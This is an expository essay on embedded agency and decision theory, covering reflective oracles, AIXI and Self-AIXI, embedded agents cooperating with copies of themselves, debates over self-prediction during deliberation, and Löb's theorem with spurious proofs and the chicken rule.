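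A program can use the oracle to estimate how likely any machine is to output 1. It first asks whether the probability is above 0.5, then asks about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten questions narrow it to a width of about 0.001. The program never runs the machine, so it avoids an endless chain of simulations even if the machine is the program itself.

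The oracle can also handle machines that may run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never halts. The oracle then answers every question about M as if M output 1 with one fixed probability between 0.3 and 0.5. For a machine that never halts, the oracle can use any probability.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The machine that does the opposite shows why randomizing helps. If x is below 0.5, the machine usually outputs 1, so the rules require the oracle to answer yes with probability 1. If x is above 0.5, the required probability is 0. If the oracle also had to give a definite answer at 0.5, the required probability would jump from 1 to 0 and never equal x. Because the oracle may randomize there, any probability from 0 to 1 is acceptable at x = 0.5, including 0.5 itself.

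Fallenstein and colleagues extend this argument to all machines and all values of p at once.

1. Give every question a probability of yes, and give every machine a supposed probability of outputting 1. These numbers may be wrong.
2. Work out which new numbers would be acceptable in light of the old ones. For each question, apply the three rules to the machine's old number. For each machine, look one step ahead. If the machine halts, its new number is 0 or 1. If it tosses a coin or consults the oracle, its new number is the average of the old numbers for the two ways it could continue, weighted by their probabilities.
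3. Apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a version for infinitely many numbers. It implies that some assignment of numbers is acceptable in light of itself.
4. In that assignment, the oracle's answers fit the machines' behaviour and the machines' behaviour fits the answers, so it describes a reflective oracle.

Kakutani's theorem requires that any mixture of two acceptable assignments is also acceptable. This requirement would fail if the rules allowed only a definite yes or no at the boundary.

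The proof does not show how to find the oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues give a method for finding suitable answers to a finite list of questions, provided that the machines in those questions call the oracle only about questions on the list, and only a limited number of times. The method turns the problem into a game. With n questions and at most B oracle calls per machine, the game has n(2B + 1) players, and any equilibrium supplies suitable answers. For example, the game for the machine that does the opposite has three players.

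### From predictions to Nash equilibrium

Agents that use a reflective oracle to make decisions end up in a Nash equilibrium. This is a combination of strategies, possibly random ones, in which no player would do better by changing only their own.

Suppose an agent has to choose between actions 0 and 1, and u(0) and u(1) are the utilities they would lead to, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a machine E that outputs 1 with probability

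(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

The probability that E outputs 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better on average. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, takes action 1 if the answer is yes, and otherwise takes action 0. For example, if action 0 pays $20, with a utility of 1, and action 1 pays $15, with a utility of 0.75, then E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the $20.

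The world that E describes can include other agents that choose in the same way and whose machines describe this agent. Each agent follows the causal formula, holding the others' strategies fixed and choosing the best response to them. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents are in a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions according to the rules. In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if two pennies match and the other wins if they differ. Two deterministic players could not both predict each other correctly, because the loser would switch. With a reflective oracle, both play heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

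The converse also holds, and for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads the agents to it. Many games have several equilibria, so there are several reflective oracles, and some lead to bad outcomes. Suppose two trading programs each have to choose an exchange. Each earns $10 if both choose the new exchange, $5 if both choose the old one, and nothing if they choose differently. There are three equilibria: both choose the new exchange, both choose the old one, or each chooses the new one with probability 1/3 and earns $3.33 on average. If the oracle leads them to the old exchange, each program correctly predicts that the other will choose it and so chooses it too, and each earns $5 when it could have earned $10.

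The rules don't always determine the oracle's answer, even for a single machine. If a machine asks about itself with p = 0.5 and outputs 1 when the answer is yes, the oracle can always answer yes, always answer no, or toss a fair coin.

### Why no program can be a reflective oracle

No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, even if it can toss coins. Suppose one could, and it always finished. A machine M could run it on every possible sequence of coin tosses and calculate fairly precisely how likely it was to answer yes when asked about M with p = 0.5. M could then output 0 if this probability was above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Since M's output would not be random, the rules would require the program to give a definite answer, which M's output would contradict. M cannot do this to a real reflective oracle. It can repeat its question many times, but the answers are random, so its output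 is random too.

As Wyeth and colleagues recount, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein showed in 2016 that a program can still approximate at least one reflective oracle by producing, for each question, a series of guesses that approaches the correct probability of yes. However, the program cannot compute how close its latest guess is, so an agent with a deadline would not know how far to trust it. Other reflective oracles cannot be approximated even in this way. The rules allow any probability for a machine that never halts, so an oracle's answers about such machines can contain information that no program could compute.

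The agents in a game must also share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate players, although they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of the same culture or for sub-agents within one system. The assumption is more natural for a single agent that uses the same oracle to predict itself and its surroundings.

### AIXI and hypotheses that leave the agent out

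AIXI, the idealized agent that leaves itself out of its environment, makes its predictions with a single formula. Let h be the history of its actions and observations, a its next action and e the observation that follows, including any reward. AIXI predicts e with a mixture, ξ, of all computable environments ν:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a)

Here w(ν | h) is AIXI's credence in ν after h. Before any observations, the weight of ν is 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation. To choose an action, it considers all possible futures, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step.

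If the true environment starts with some weight in AIXI's mixture, AIXI's predictions approach the correct ones. Game theorists call this condition a "grain of truth". It fails if the environment contains a second AIXI, since no environment in the mixture does. Adding the second AIXI's strategy to the mixture does not solve the problem, because it changes the predictions, which may change the best strategy to one that is also missing.

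Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a set of strategies without this gap. The set contains every computable strategy and the best responses of agents that are uncertain which strategies in the set the others are using. Ideal Bayesian players with such beliefs eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium if they play a known game repeatedly and see one another's moves. An ideal Bayesian player never has to randomize, but in matching pennies these players learn to, because the oracle breaks the tie at random when the two actions look equally good.

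### Hibbard's self-modelling agent

AIXI's planning requires more computation than any real agent can perform. An agent with limited computing power also has trouble deciding whether to acquire more, because it cannot use its present resources to work out what it would do with greater ones. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* proposes an agent that learns the value of its actions from its own record.

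After t steps, the agent looks back at each earlier action and calculates how well things have gone since. Let uⱼ be its utility at step j, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later utilities. The recorded value of the action at step i is

(Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ uⱼ) / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹), summing from j = i to t

The division corrects for the short record, on the assumption that utility will continue at the same weighted average. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the agent's utility was 0.8 just after an action and 0.4 at the next step. The sum is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, and dividing by 0.75 gives about 1.33, which is the discounted sum of a utility of 0.67 at every step, continued indefinitely.

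The agent adds these values to its history as if they were observations. It looks for the program that best explains the extended history, favoring short programs, and uses that program to predict the value of each possible next action. It then takes the action with the highest predicted value.

This agent does not look beyond its next action, so it makes no assumption about what its own program will be like later. If the trading program's contracts had gone better each time it bought more memory, its model could predict that buying memory would help again. Hibbard compares this to research by D. R. Ferreira, who found an approximate relation between how many moves ahead a chess program searches and its playing strength. A designer can use the relation to predict an improved program's strength before building it.

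The recorded values also reflect what the agent did next. If it bought memory and then used it badly, the purchase gets a low value, even if the agent would now use it well. An action with immediate drawbacks and later benefits will look bad at first, because the record after it is still short. A good model of the history might correct for both effects, but Hibbard offers no proof or experiment showing how well the agent would do.

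Hibbard also discusses a circularity that arises if designers define utility in terms of the agent's own model of the world. The model has to explain the recorded values, the values depend on utility, and utility depends on the model. He solves this by calculating utility with the model from an earlier step.

Unlike AIXI, this agent is computable in principle. Hibbard works only with finite sets because, according to current physics, our universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information. But the resources needed to find the best model grow exponentially with the length of the history, so a real agent would have to approximate it.

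### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is closer to AIXI but replaces planning with a prediction of its own later actions. It has a mixture of environments, ξ, and a separate mixture of policies, ζ, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions from histories. ζ represents its beliefs about which policy it is following. After history h, it chooses

the action a that maximizes V(h, a; ξ, ζ)

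V is the expected discounted total of future rewards if the agent takes action a now, its surroundings respond as ξ predicts, and its later actions follow ζ. AIXI uses the same rule, except that it assumes the best possible later actions instead of ζ.

For example, suppose the broker offers the trading program either $60 now or a voucher that it can exchange tomorrow for one of two contracts, worth $100 and $20. AIXI would value the voucher at $100 if it knew which contract was better. If Self-AIXI expects to choose the better contract with probability 0.4, it values the voucher at 0.4 × $100 + 0.6 × $20 = $52 and takes the $60. After seeing itself choose well in many similar cases, it might raise the probability to 0.9. It would then value the voucher at $92 and choose it over the $60.

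Every action in the agent's record was the best one given its self-model at the time. ζ can learn this pattern and predict that the agent will keep choosing this way. Reinforcement learning systems such as MuZero similarly train a model to predict the result of a search that takes a lot of computation, then use the model to guide later searches.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. Their argument assumed that Self-AIXI's own policy is one of the policies ζ covers, but they did not construct a set of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues do so with a reflective oracle. They take all the policies that a program can carry out with the oracle's help, and prove that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to this set in two cases:

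- a program can calculate the predictions of ξ to any desired precision without the oracle;
- ξ covers all environments that a program can simulate with the same oracle.

In both cases, ζ must belong to the set and give some weight to every policy in it. A program must also be able to calculate the discounting of later rewards to any desired precision. The second result is more useful because Wyeth and colleagues have no method for listing all the environments of the first kind, so ξ cannot simply be a mixture of them all.

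The construction of ζ relies on Kleene's theorem, which lets a program obtain its own source code. To make its next prediction, the program that computes ζ needs the probabilities it assigned to the agent's earlier actions. It gets them by querying the oracle about its own code, so it doesn't have to run itself.

The result shows that Self-AIXI can have consistent beliefs about its own policy, but does not complete the proof that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI. That proof also needs a condition called "reasonable off-policy", which Wyeth and colleagues describe as technical and slightly unnatural. Nobody has yet shown that the condition holds for any pair of policy and environment sets. The voucher example suggests why consistent beliefs are not enough. If the program always takes the $60, it never sees what it would do with a voucher, so its self-model could be wrong about that even if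 it is accurate about everything the program does.

### Predicting oneself and the world together

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself are separate from its beliefs about its environment, so its own actions tell it nothing about how others will act. The embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues propose have a single mixture, ρ, of universes, each of which produces both the agent's actions and its observations. When the agent takes action a after history h, the weight of each universe λ changes:

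w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

A universe gains weight if it assigned the agent's action a higher probability than the mixture did. Each universe also describes the agent's surroundings, so the agent's expectations about those surroundings may also change. Meulemans and colleagues remark that such agents act as if their actions determined which universe they live in.

The update is undefined for an action to which ρ gives probability 0, so the agent must never be completely certain of what it will do. To ensure this, the mixture only needs to include a universe in which everything happens at random.

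The simplest version of the agent looks one step ahead and uses ρ to predict its own later actions, as Self-AIXI uses ζ. Other versions plan k steps ahead. As the self-model learns to predict the results of this planning, planning another k steps on top is like planning 2k steps, and so on. Under some further assumptions, the agent eventually acts as if it had planned without limit.

If the true universe has some weight in ρ, the agent's predictions of both its observations and its own actions approach the correct ones. This condition is harder to meet than for an ordinary learner because the true universe contains the agent. Changing the starting weights may change how the agent acts, and therefore which universe it has to predict. Joint AIXI, the version that Wyeth and Hutter studied, does not meet the condition because its hypotheses do not include its own behaviour.

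Meulemans and colleagues meet the condition in two ways. The first uses a reflective oracle. The second, which is new, uses what they call a reflective universal inductor, a predictor whose hypotheses include universes where agents use that same predictor. Its predictions must be correct for agents that act on them, so it is also a kind of fixed point. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such an inductor exists. With either method, agents can predict each other without an infinite regress.

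### Why similar agents can cooperate

The prisoner's dilemma shows how an agent's own action can change what it expects another agent to do. Meulemans and colleagues consider an agent that plays once against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Suppose an agent is fairly sure, but not certain, that its opponent thinks as it does. Before choosing, it gives these weights to four universes:

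| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| **Agent defects** | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If the agent cooperates, only the top row remains, so it expects the opponent to cooperate with probability 0.9. If it defects, it expects the opponent to defect with probability 0.9. The two actions are therefore worth

Cooperating: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8

Defecting: 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2

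The agent cooperates. With these payoffs, it would cooperate whenever it thought the opponent was more than 75% likely to make the same choice. Neither player's action affects the other's in any of the four universes. The actions are connected only because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in.

Meulemans and colleagues measure this connection by comparing the weight of a universe with the weight it would have if the agent's beliefs about its own policy π and its environment ν were independent:

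S = log ( w(λ) / (w(π) × w(ν)) )

This is log₂(0.45 / (0.5 × 0.5)), or about 0.85 bits, for the universe in which both cooperate, and it is negative for a universe in which they act differently.

Meulemans and colleagues also argue that an agent should expect such similarities. Describing a universe with two unrelated programs of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits for the programs, but little more than 1,000 if they are identical. A prior that favours short descriptions therefore gives far more weight to the universe with identical programs. They prove that with such a prior, the average of S is always positive. This doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the average may be too small to matter in a particular game.

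They introduce two kinds of equilibrium for embedded agents, which correspond to older ones for agents that treat their own choices as independent of everyone else's:

| | Independent choices | Embedded agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Each agent relies on its own beliefs** | Subjective Nash equilibrium | Subjective embedded equilibrium |
| **All agents share accurate knowledge** | Nash equilibrium | Embedded equilibrium |

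In a subjective Nash equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. An agent may still be wrong about what would follow from actions it never takes. The embedded version of this equilibrium adds beliefs about the agent itself and about how its actions are correlated with those of others. An embedded equilibrium instead takes account of how similar the agents actually are. It can include mutual cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

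In repeated games, embedded agents whose mixtures contain a grain of truth come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, but they approach an embedded equilibrium only under additional conditions. When agents receive different private observations, Meulemans and colleagues prove convergence only to a version of the subjective equilibrium in which those observations may be correlated.

### Whether one's own act should count as evidence

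A causal decision theorist would object that the agent should defect, because its choice doesn't affect its opponent and defecting yields 1 more whatever the opponent does.

The framework also allows a causal version of the agent, which updates the weights after observations but not after its own actions. In the example, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to the opponent cooperating, whatever it does itself. Cooperating is then worth 1 and defecting is worth 2, so it defects. According to Wyeth and colleagues, one equation in the original Self-AIXI paper does not update on the latest action, which would make Self-AIXI follow a kind of causal decision theory. They think the omission was probably a mistake.

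Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential version because it gives agents ways to cooperate that the causal version does not, and because it fits current AI models, which estimate ordinary conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for causal interventions. They set aside other proposals, which they consider hard to formalize in their setting. One of these is functional decision theory, which evaluates the possible outputs of the decision procedure instead of single acts.

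The second reason is about what is practical to build and does not answer the causal objection. The first is stronger, because two embedded agents with the beliefs in the example get 2 each, while two causal agents with the same beliefs get 1 each. But a causal theorist can reply that each embedded agent would have got 3 by defecting. An embedded agent facing an exact copy can answer that it could never have got 3, because the copy would have defected too.

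Meulemans and colleagues also prove that agents who take similarities into account predict at least as well on average as agents who ignore them, if their prior describes how often such similarities occur. A causal theorist can accept this and still defect, because they can agree that the opponent will probably do the same as the agent but deny that this is a reason to cooperate.

The smoking lesion is a harder case for the evidential version. An embedded agent may refuse to smoke for the same reason that it cooperates with its copy, if the universes in its mixture link smoking to the lesion and its history has not revealed its wish to smoke. The measure S does not distinguish the two cases because, as Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge, it measures any connection between an agent's policy and its environment, whether or not the connection comes from similar reasoning.

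## Learning one's own choice before making it

The embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues assign probabilities to their own next actions and use those probabilities to choose. Some philosophers think a rational agent cannot do this, a view Isaac Levi summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction." On this view, an observer may have a credence about whether the trading program will sign a contract, and the program may have one about whether it will sign another next week. But the program should have no credence about whether it will sign the current contract while it is still deciding.

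Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. According to the weak thesis, an agent does not give a probability of 0 or 1 to any option it is choosing among. According to the strong thesis, it does not give these options any probability at all. Levi and Wolfgang Spohn, the main defenders of the strong thesis, both argue for it by considering bets.

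### Betting on one's own choice

One way to measure an agent's credence is to find the price at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet. If that price is $90 for a bet that pays $200, the agent's credence in winning is 90/200, or 0.45. For small sums, this fraction should not depend on the size of the payout.

Spohn argued in 1977 that there is no such fraction for bets on one's own choice. Suppose signing the contract is worth $20 to the trading program and refusing is worth $24. Someone offers it a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if it signs. The $5 profit would make signing worth $25, so the program should take the bet and sign. If the bet instead costs $4 and pays $6, signing is worth only $22, so the program should decline the bet and refuse. Both bets cost two thirds of what they pay, but the program should take only the first. Because its response depends on the profit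 and not on the odds, the response does not reveal a credence.

Levi treats the choice and the bet as a single decision. Suppose signing is worth $20, refusing is worth nothing, and a bet that costs $9 pays $10 if the program signs. The program has four options:

| | Takes the bet | Declines the bet |
|---|---|---|
| **Signs** | $21 | $20 |
| **Refuses** | −$9 | $0 |

The program should sign and take the bet. The same is true at any price below $10, and at $10 it breaks even on the bet. The fair price is therefore $10, which would make the program certain that it will sign. Levi holds that agents cannot treat an option as available if they are certain they will not choose it. If so, only the best options are available, and the principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out. To avoid this result, he denies that the program should have a credence about its choice.

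Rabinowicz objects that being willing to sign and bet is not the same as being willing to bet. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he will not accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Similarly, a program that doubts it will sign should not pay $10 for a chance to win $10. Levi replies in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) that the program controls both signing and betting, so this doubt does not arise. If it could only wait to see whether it would sign, it would not be deliberating.

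Rabinowicz accepts that bets cannot measure these credences. Offering the program a bet on signing gives it a new reason to sign, which changes the probability the bet was supposed to measure. With a future choice, we can imagine that the agent forgets the bet right after taking it, but with a present choice there is no time to forget. He concludes that credences are not always betting rates, rather than that the agent has none. This is the more cautious conclusion, because a quantity can exist even if measuring it changes it.

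### Whether credences about one's choice are useful

Levi grants that an agent can have credences about its choice without contradicting itself, but he calls them "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". Spohn similarly argues that people choose the act they like most, regardless of how probable it is.

James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, agrees that these credences should not help to justify an act, but he thinks the ability to form them is essential to human agency. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a reply to Levi's side. According to the reply, it is always a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should do it", but an agent can have these credences without committing the fallacy as long as the probability of an act is not used to calculate any act's expected utility.

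Rabinowicz suggests that an agent's credences about what it will choose can save it time, since it can give little thought to an unattractive option that it is unlikely to choose. He suggests that these credences also explain why some decisions are unstable. Suppose a trader wants to avoid a rival who is good at predicting which of two exchanges he will use. As he begins to favour one exchange, he becomes more confident that the rival will be there, so the other looks better. When he begins to favour the other, the first looks better for the same reason.

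In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek argues that the strong thesis would also rule out many other credences. Suppose he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Under the thesis, he can have no credence about whether she will worry while he deliberates, because that would give him a credence about his own choice. If he knows that a twin will choose as he does, he can have no credence about the twin's choice either. Likewise, the trading program could have no credence about what an exact copy will do with the same offer. Hájek adds that these credences would have to disappear when an agent started deliberating and return when it finished, although in standard Bayesian theory credences change only in response to evidence.

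He also rejects a step in Levi's argument. A rational agent does not have to be certain that it will choose rationally. Even an agent that is certain of this may not have worked out which option is best, so it can still be uncertain what it will choose. An agent that could see the best option immediately would not need to deliberate.

In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) consider the dispute largely terminological. In a model that goes back to Frank Ramsey, to have a credence is to be disposed to accept some gambles and reject others. A gamble on one's own present choice just adds a reward to one of the options, so the model has no place for credences about that choice. The model is easy to extend, for example by letting a digital assistant's estimates of what a person will do fill the gaps in his own credences. Liu and Price argue that Joyce, unlike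 Levi, counts intentions as a kind of belief. Joyce also comes close to Levi's view by accepting that a deliberating agent may legitimately ignore evidence about what she is likely to do.

Others think an agent can form a view of its future by making a decision, without such evidence. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues that people are entitled to rely on their own agency until something shows they are wrong, so they can go directly from reasons for doing something to expecting that they will do it.

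The trading program has a credence about its own signature only if its designer builds one in. The program then needs a way to evaluate options that it is certain it will not choose.

### An act with probability zero

The evidential formula weighs each outcome by its probability given the act. The usual definition of this conditional probability is

P(B | A) = P(A & B) / P(A), provided that P(A) > 0

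Suppose the trading program is certain that it will sign. Then P(refuse) = 0 and P(refuse & profit) = 0, so the probability of a profit given that it refuses is 0/0, which is undefined. The program cannot calculate the expected utility of refusing, so it cannot check that signing is better.

One could instead treat conditional probabilities as basic, so that an agent can have one even when the condition has probability 0. Rabinowicz suggests requiring an agent's probabilities to obey the formula only when the condition has positive probability. This removes the division by zero, but places almost no restriction on what the agent expects from an act it is certain not to perform. The program could believe that refusing would bankrupt it, and no observation would correct this belief as long as it kept signing.

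In a comment on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post, Demski describes the same problem for someone who knows they will take $10 rather than $5. If they try to imagine taking the $5, they may conclude something absurd, such as that they would have to be blind. This does no harm, because they take the $10. But an agent could also be certain that it will take the $5, and have equally absurd beliefs about taking the $10.

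### Formal proof and Löb's theorem

An agent that reasons by formal proof can reach this position without making a mistake. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a program can check it. A statement is provable in a system if the system has such a proof of it. Statements about programs and proofs can be translated into statements about numbers, so Peano Arithmetic can prove facts about what a program does and about what it can itself prove.

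Write □P for "P is provable", and → for "implies". One might expect a system to prove □P → P for every statement P, because that only expresses confidence in its own proofs. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that a consistent system cannot:

If a system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

In other words, the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can prove P. The theorem applies to Peano Arithmetic and to other systems that can prove statements about their own proofs in the same way. Its proof uses a statement L that is equivalent to □L → P, or "if L is provable, then P". L refers to itself, and it exists for much the same reason that a program can obtain its own source code.

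1. Suppose L is provable. The system can check the proof, so □L is provable too. L and □L together imply P, so P is also provable. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves □L → □P.
2. By assumption, the system proves □P → P. Combining this with step 1, it proves □L → P.
3. This is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L.
4. The system can check that proof, so it also proves □L. By step 2, it proves P.

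Löb's theorem matters for agents because a proof about an agent's action can affect the action. Suppose the agent's proof system proves "if it is provable that this agent takes the $5, then it takes the $5". By the theorem, the system also proves that the agent takes the $5. The essay *On decision-prediction fixed points* connects the theorem with the idea that an agent with a good enough model of itself makes its decision in the process of predicting it.

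### An agent that searches for proofs

In the forum post *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, cousin_it, who also commented on Christiano's essay, describes a deterministic agent that chooses by proving theorems about its own actions. The agent is a program, agent(), that outputs an action. A larger program, world(), runs the agent and outputs a utility. The agent has the source code of both and follows this procedure:

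```
for each action A and utility U, search for a proof of
    "agent() = A implies world() = U"
when the search ends, take the action with the highest U found
```

In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent can prove from the text of world(), without examining its own code, that taking one box implies $1,000,000 and taking both implies $1,000. It therefore takes one box.

In formal logic, "A implies B" is true whenever A is false. The theorem about taking both boxes is therefore true simply because the agent takes only one. The theorem about taking one box is more useful, because the agent makes its premise true by taking one box, so its conclusion must be true too.

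If the agent's proof system is consistent and its search is long enough, it cannot prove that an action it does not take leads to two different payoffs. Suppose it could prove that taking both boxes implies $1,000 and also that it implies $2,000. Then taking both boxes would imply a contradiction, and therefore every statement, including that the agent gets a billion dollars. The agent would find this proof and take both boxes, so its proof system would be inconsistent. The agent cannot use this argument itself, because it would have to prove that its own system is consistent.

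The agent has this protection because it searches for proofs, and would lose it if it relied on a source whose statements were merely true. In a commenter's example, action 1 gives a utility of 1,000 and action 2 gives 5. Suppose the agent relies on a module that assigns a probability of 99% to each of the statements "action 1 implies a utility of 1" and "action 2 implies a utility of 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, the first only because the agent did not take action 1. The agent ends up with 995 less than it could have had, even though the module assigned high probabilities to true statements.

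### Choosing between $5 and $10

A small change to the agent lets a proof mislead it in the same way. Suppose it has to take either $5 or $10, and world() outputs the amount it takes. Instead of collecting theorems about each action, it looks for one proof that compares them:

```
search for a proof of a statement of the form
    "agent() = 5 implies world() = x, and
     agent() = 10 implies world() = y"
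if there is one with x greater than y, take the $5
otherwise, take the $10
```

The rule looks sensible because the agent takes the $5 only if it has proved that doing so is better. Let S be the statement "agent() = 5 implies world() = 5, and agent() = 10 implies world() = 0".

1. Suppose S is provable and the search is long enough to find the proof.
2. In S, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent takes the $5.
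3. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so "agent() = 10" is false. The second half of S is therefore true as well.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if S is provable, then S is true. The agent's system can prove this too, because it only has to follow the agent's code.
6. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

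This is a spurious proof, meaning a valid proof about an action whose conclusion holds only because the agent does not take that action. The agent's system may still be consistent. If the agent had found no proof, it would have taken the $10. Because the search has a limit, a full version of the argument needs a form of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, but the result is the same if the search is long enough.

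The agent in cousin_it's post avoids this trap. It collects all the theorems it can find, including the easy one that taking the $10 implies getting $10, and takes the action that they link to the highest utility. Finding S would not make it take the $5, so step 2 fails. One commenter doubted that this agent would choose badly in any world, unless the world was so complicated that the necessary proofs were too long to find. But an agent with little time may have to act on the first comparison it can prove, so the order in which it finds proofs matters.

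### Defying proofs about oneself

The easy theorem shows how to detect the spurious proof. If taking the $10 implies getting $10 and also implies getting nothing, the agent cannot take the $10. So whenever the spurious proof exists, there is also a proof that the agent will not take the $10.

Under the "chicken rule", an agent first looks for proofs that it will not take a particular action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. If the agent's proof system is consistent, the agent never finds such a proof, because it would then do what the system had proved it would not do. If the search is long enough, there can be no proof of S either, since a proof of S would lead to a proof that the agent will not take some action. According to Garrabrant, an agent with this rule will eventually prove that taking the $5 gets it $5 and taking the $10 gets it $10.

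In the comments, a reader called Shmi asked how an agent could act against an accurate prediction of its own algorithm. He suggested that if the prediction is wrong, the agent needs a better way of analysing algorithms. Nesov replied that a designer can write an agent that responds to any prediction with any action. Designers use this freedom deliberately in the chicken rule, and the self-referring trading program used it to defeat the broker's predictor.

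The chicken rule prevents an agent from proving what it will do. Suppose the trading program follows the rule and can buy a contract for $150. Its designer wants it to prove that it never pays more than $100, but if it found such a proof, it would buy the $150 contract. The rule also depends on the axioms being consistent. If they are not, the agent can prove that it will not take some disastrous action, and will therefore take it.

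Garrabrant points out a subtler weakness in the rule, which assumes that an agent that proves a statement also proves its simple consequences. An agent that searches for proofs at random might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take the $5". The rule would then not apply, and the agent could use the longer statement to complete the argument from Löb's theorem.

### Exploring at random

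An agent can also avoid certainty about its choice by sometimes acting at random. If it takes a random action with a small probability ε, every action has a positive probability, so every conditional expectation is defined. It also cannot correctly prove that it will never take the $10. Garrabrant stresses that the agent must really explore. If it only pretended to be uncertain, its uncertainty would not be justified.

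Real exploration can be dangerous because some actions are irreversible. Suppose an agent explores 1% of the time and one of its two actions is to shut itself down. It has a 0.5% chance of shutting itself down by accident at each decision, and over 1,000 decisions that chance rises to more than 99%.

Exploring can also mislead an agent about what would happen if it chose the same action deliberately. In Garrabrant's example, an agent wins a game if its penny matches the predictor's. The predictor knows how likely the agent is to play heads, but not which side it will play. The predictor plays heads if this probability is below 1/2, and otherwise tails. An agent that plays heads with probability 0.1 wins whenever it plays heads, so it wins 10% of the time. At probability 0.2, it wins 20% of the time. If it concludes that always playing heads will always win, and does so, it will lose every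 time.

Copies cause another difficulty, which Garrabrant uses to argue against a proposal in which an agent ignores proofs about its own action. In his example, an agent and a twin with the same source code each choose between $5 and $10, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent can still use Löb's theorem to prove that its twin takes the $5, and it then concludes that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing.

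Independent exploration does not help two copies of an agent learn to take $10 instead of $5 when they are paid only if they make the same choice. Suppose both normally take the $5 and each takes the $10 by chance 1% of the time. When one explores, the other takes the $10 only 1% of the time, so exploring earns 10 cents on average, compared with $4.95 for taking the $5. Their experience therefore supports taking the $5, although each would get $10 if they switched together. If they shared the same random draws, exploring would earn $10, but the designer would have to know in advance where all the agent's copies were to arrange this.

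### Treating oneself as an outside agent

Another remedy is for the agent to model itself as it would any other agent. We can easily predict what somebody else would get by taking $10, even if we are sure they will take $5. In the simple version, the agent replaces agent() in the text of world() with 5, runs the program, and then does the same with 10. It gets the right answers without proving anything about its own choice.

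This works only if the agent can find every place where the world depends on it. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might use a differently written program, agent2(), that always gives the same output as agent(). If the agent replaces only agent(), it leaves the prediction unchanged and takes both boxes. The proof-searching agent can do better if it proves the two programs give the same output. By Rice's theorem, though, no method can recognise every such program.

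Shmi proposed that an agent who knows it will take the $10 should reason about an almost identical agent who takes the $5. Garrabrant answered, "Sure. How do you do that?" Several changes to the agent would make it take the $5, and each may affect something else in the world. For example, a change to its code might change only its own action, or its twin's as well. The agent needs a rule for deciding which changes to consider, which was the original problem.

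Proofs about an outside agent also lack an advantage of proofs about oneself. In cousin_it's design, the agent makes the theorem with the highest utility come true by making its premise true. An agent cannot do this for a theorem about another agent's action, and cousin_it warns that applying the method to another agent would fail badly.

### An agent that simulates its predictor

An agent can do worse because it knows something about its own choice, even if it has no false beliefs about its options. In 2011, cousin_it posted an example on the forum LessWrong, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The predictor uses a short argument to predict the agent's choice, and the agent can simulate the predictor before choosing. LessWrong's page *Agent Simulates Predictor* collects later discussions of the problem.

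Suppose the agent runs the simulation and then takes whatever action is best given the result. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent takes both. The predictor can work this out without fully simulating the agent, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that could not simulate the predictor might take only the opaque box and get $1 million.

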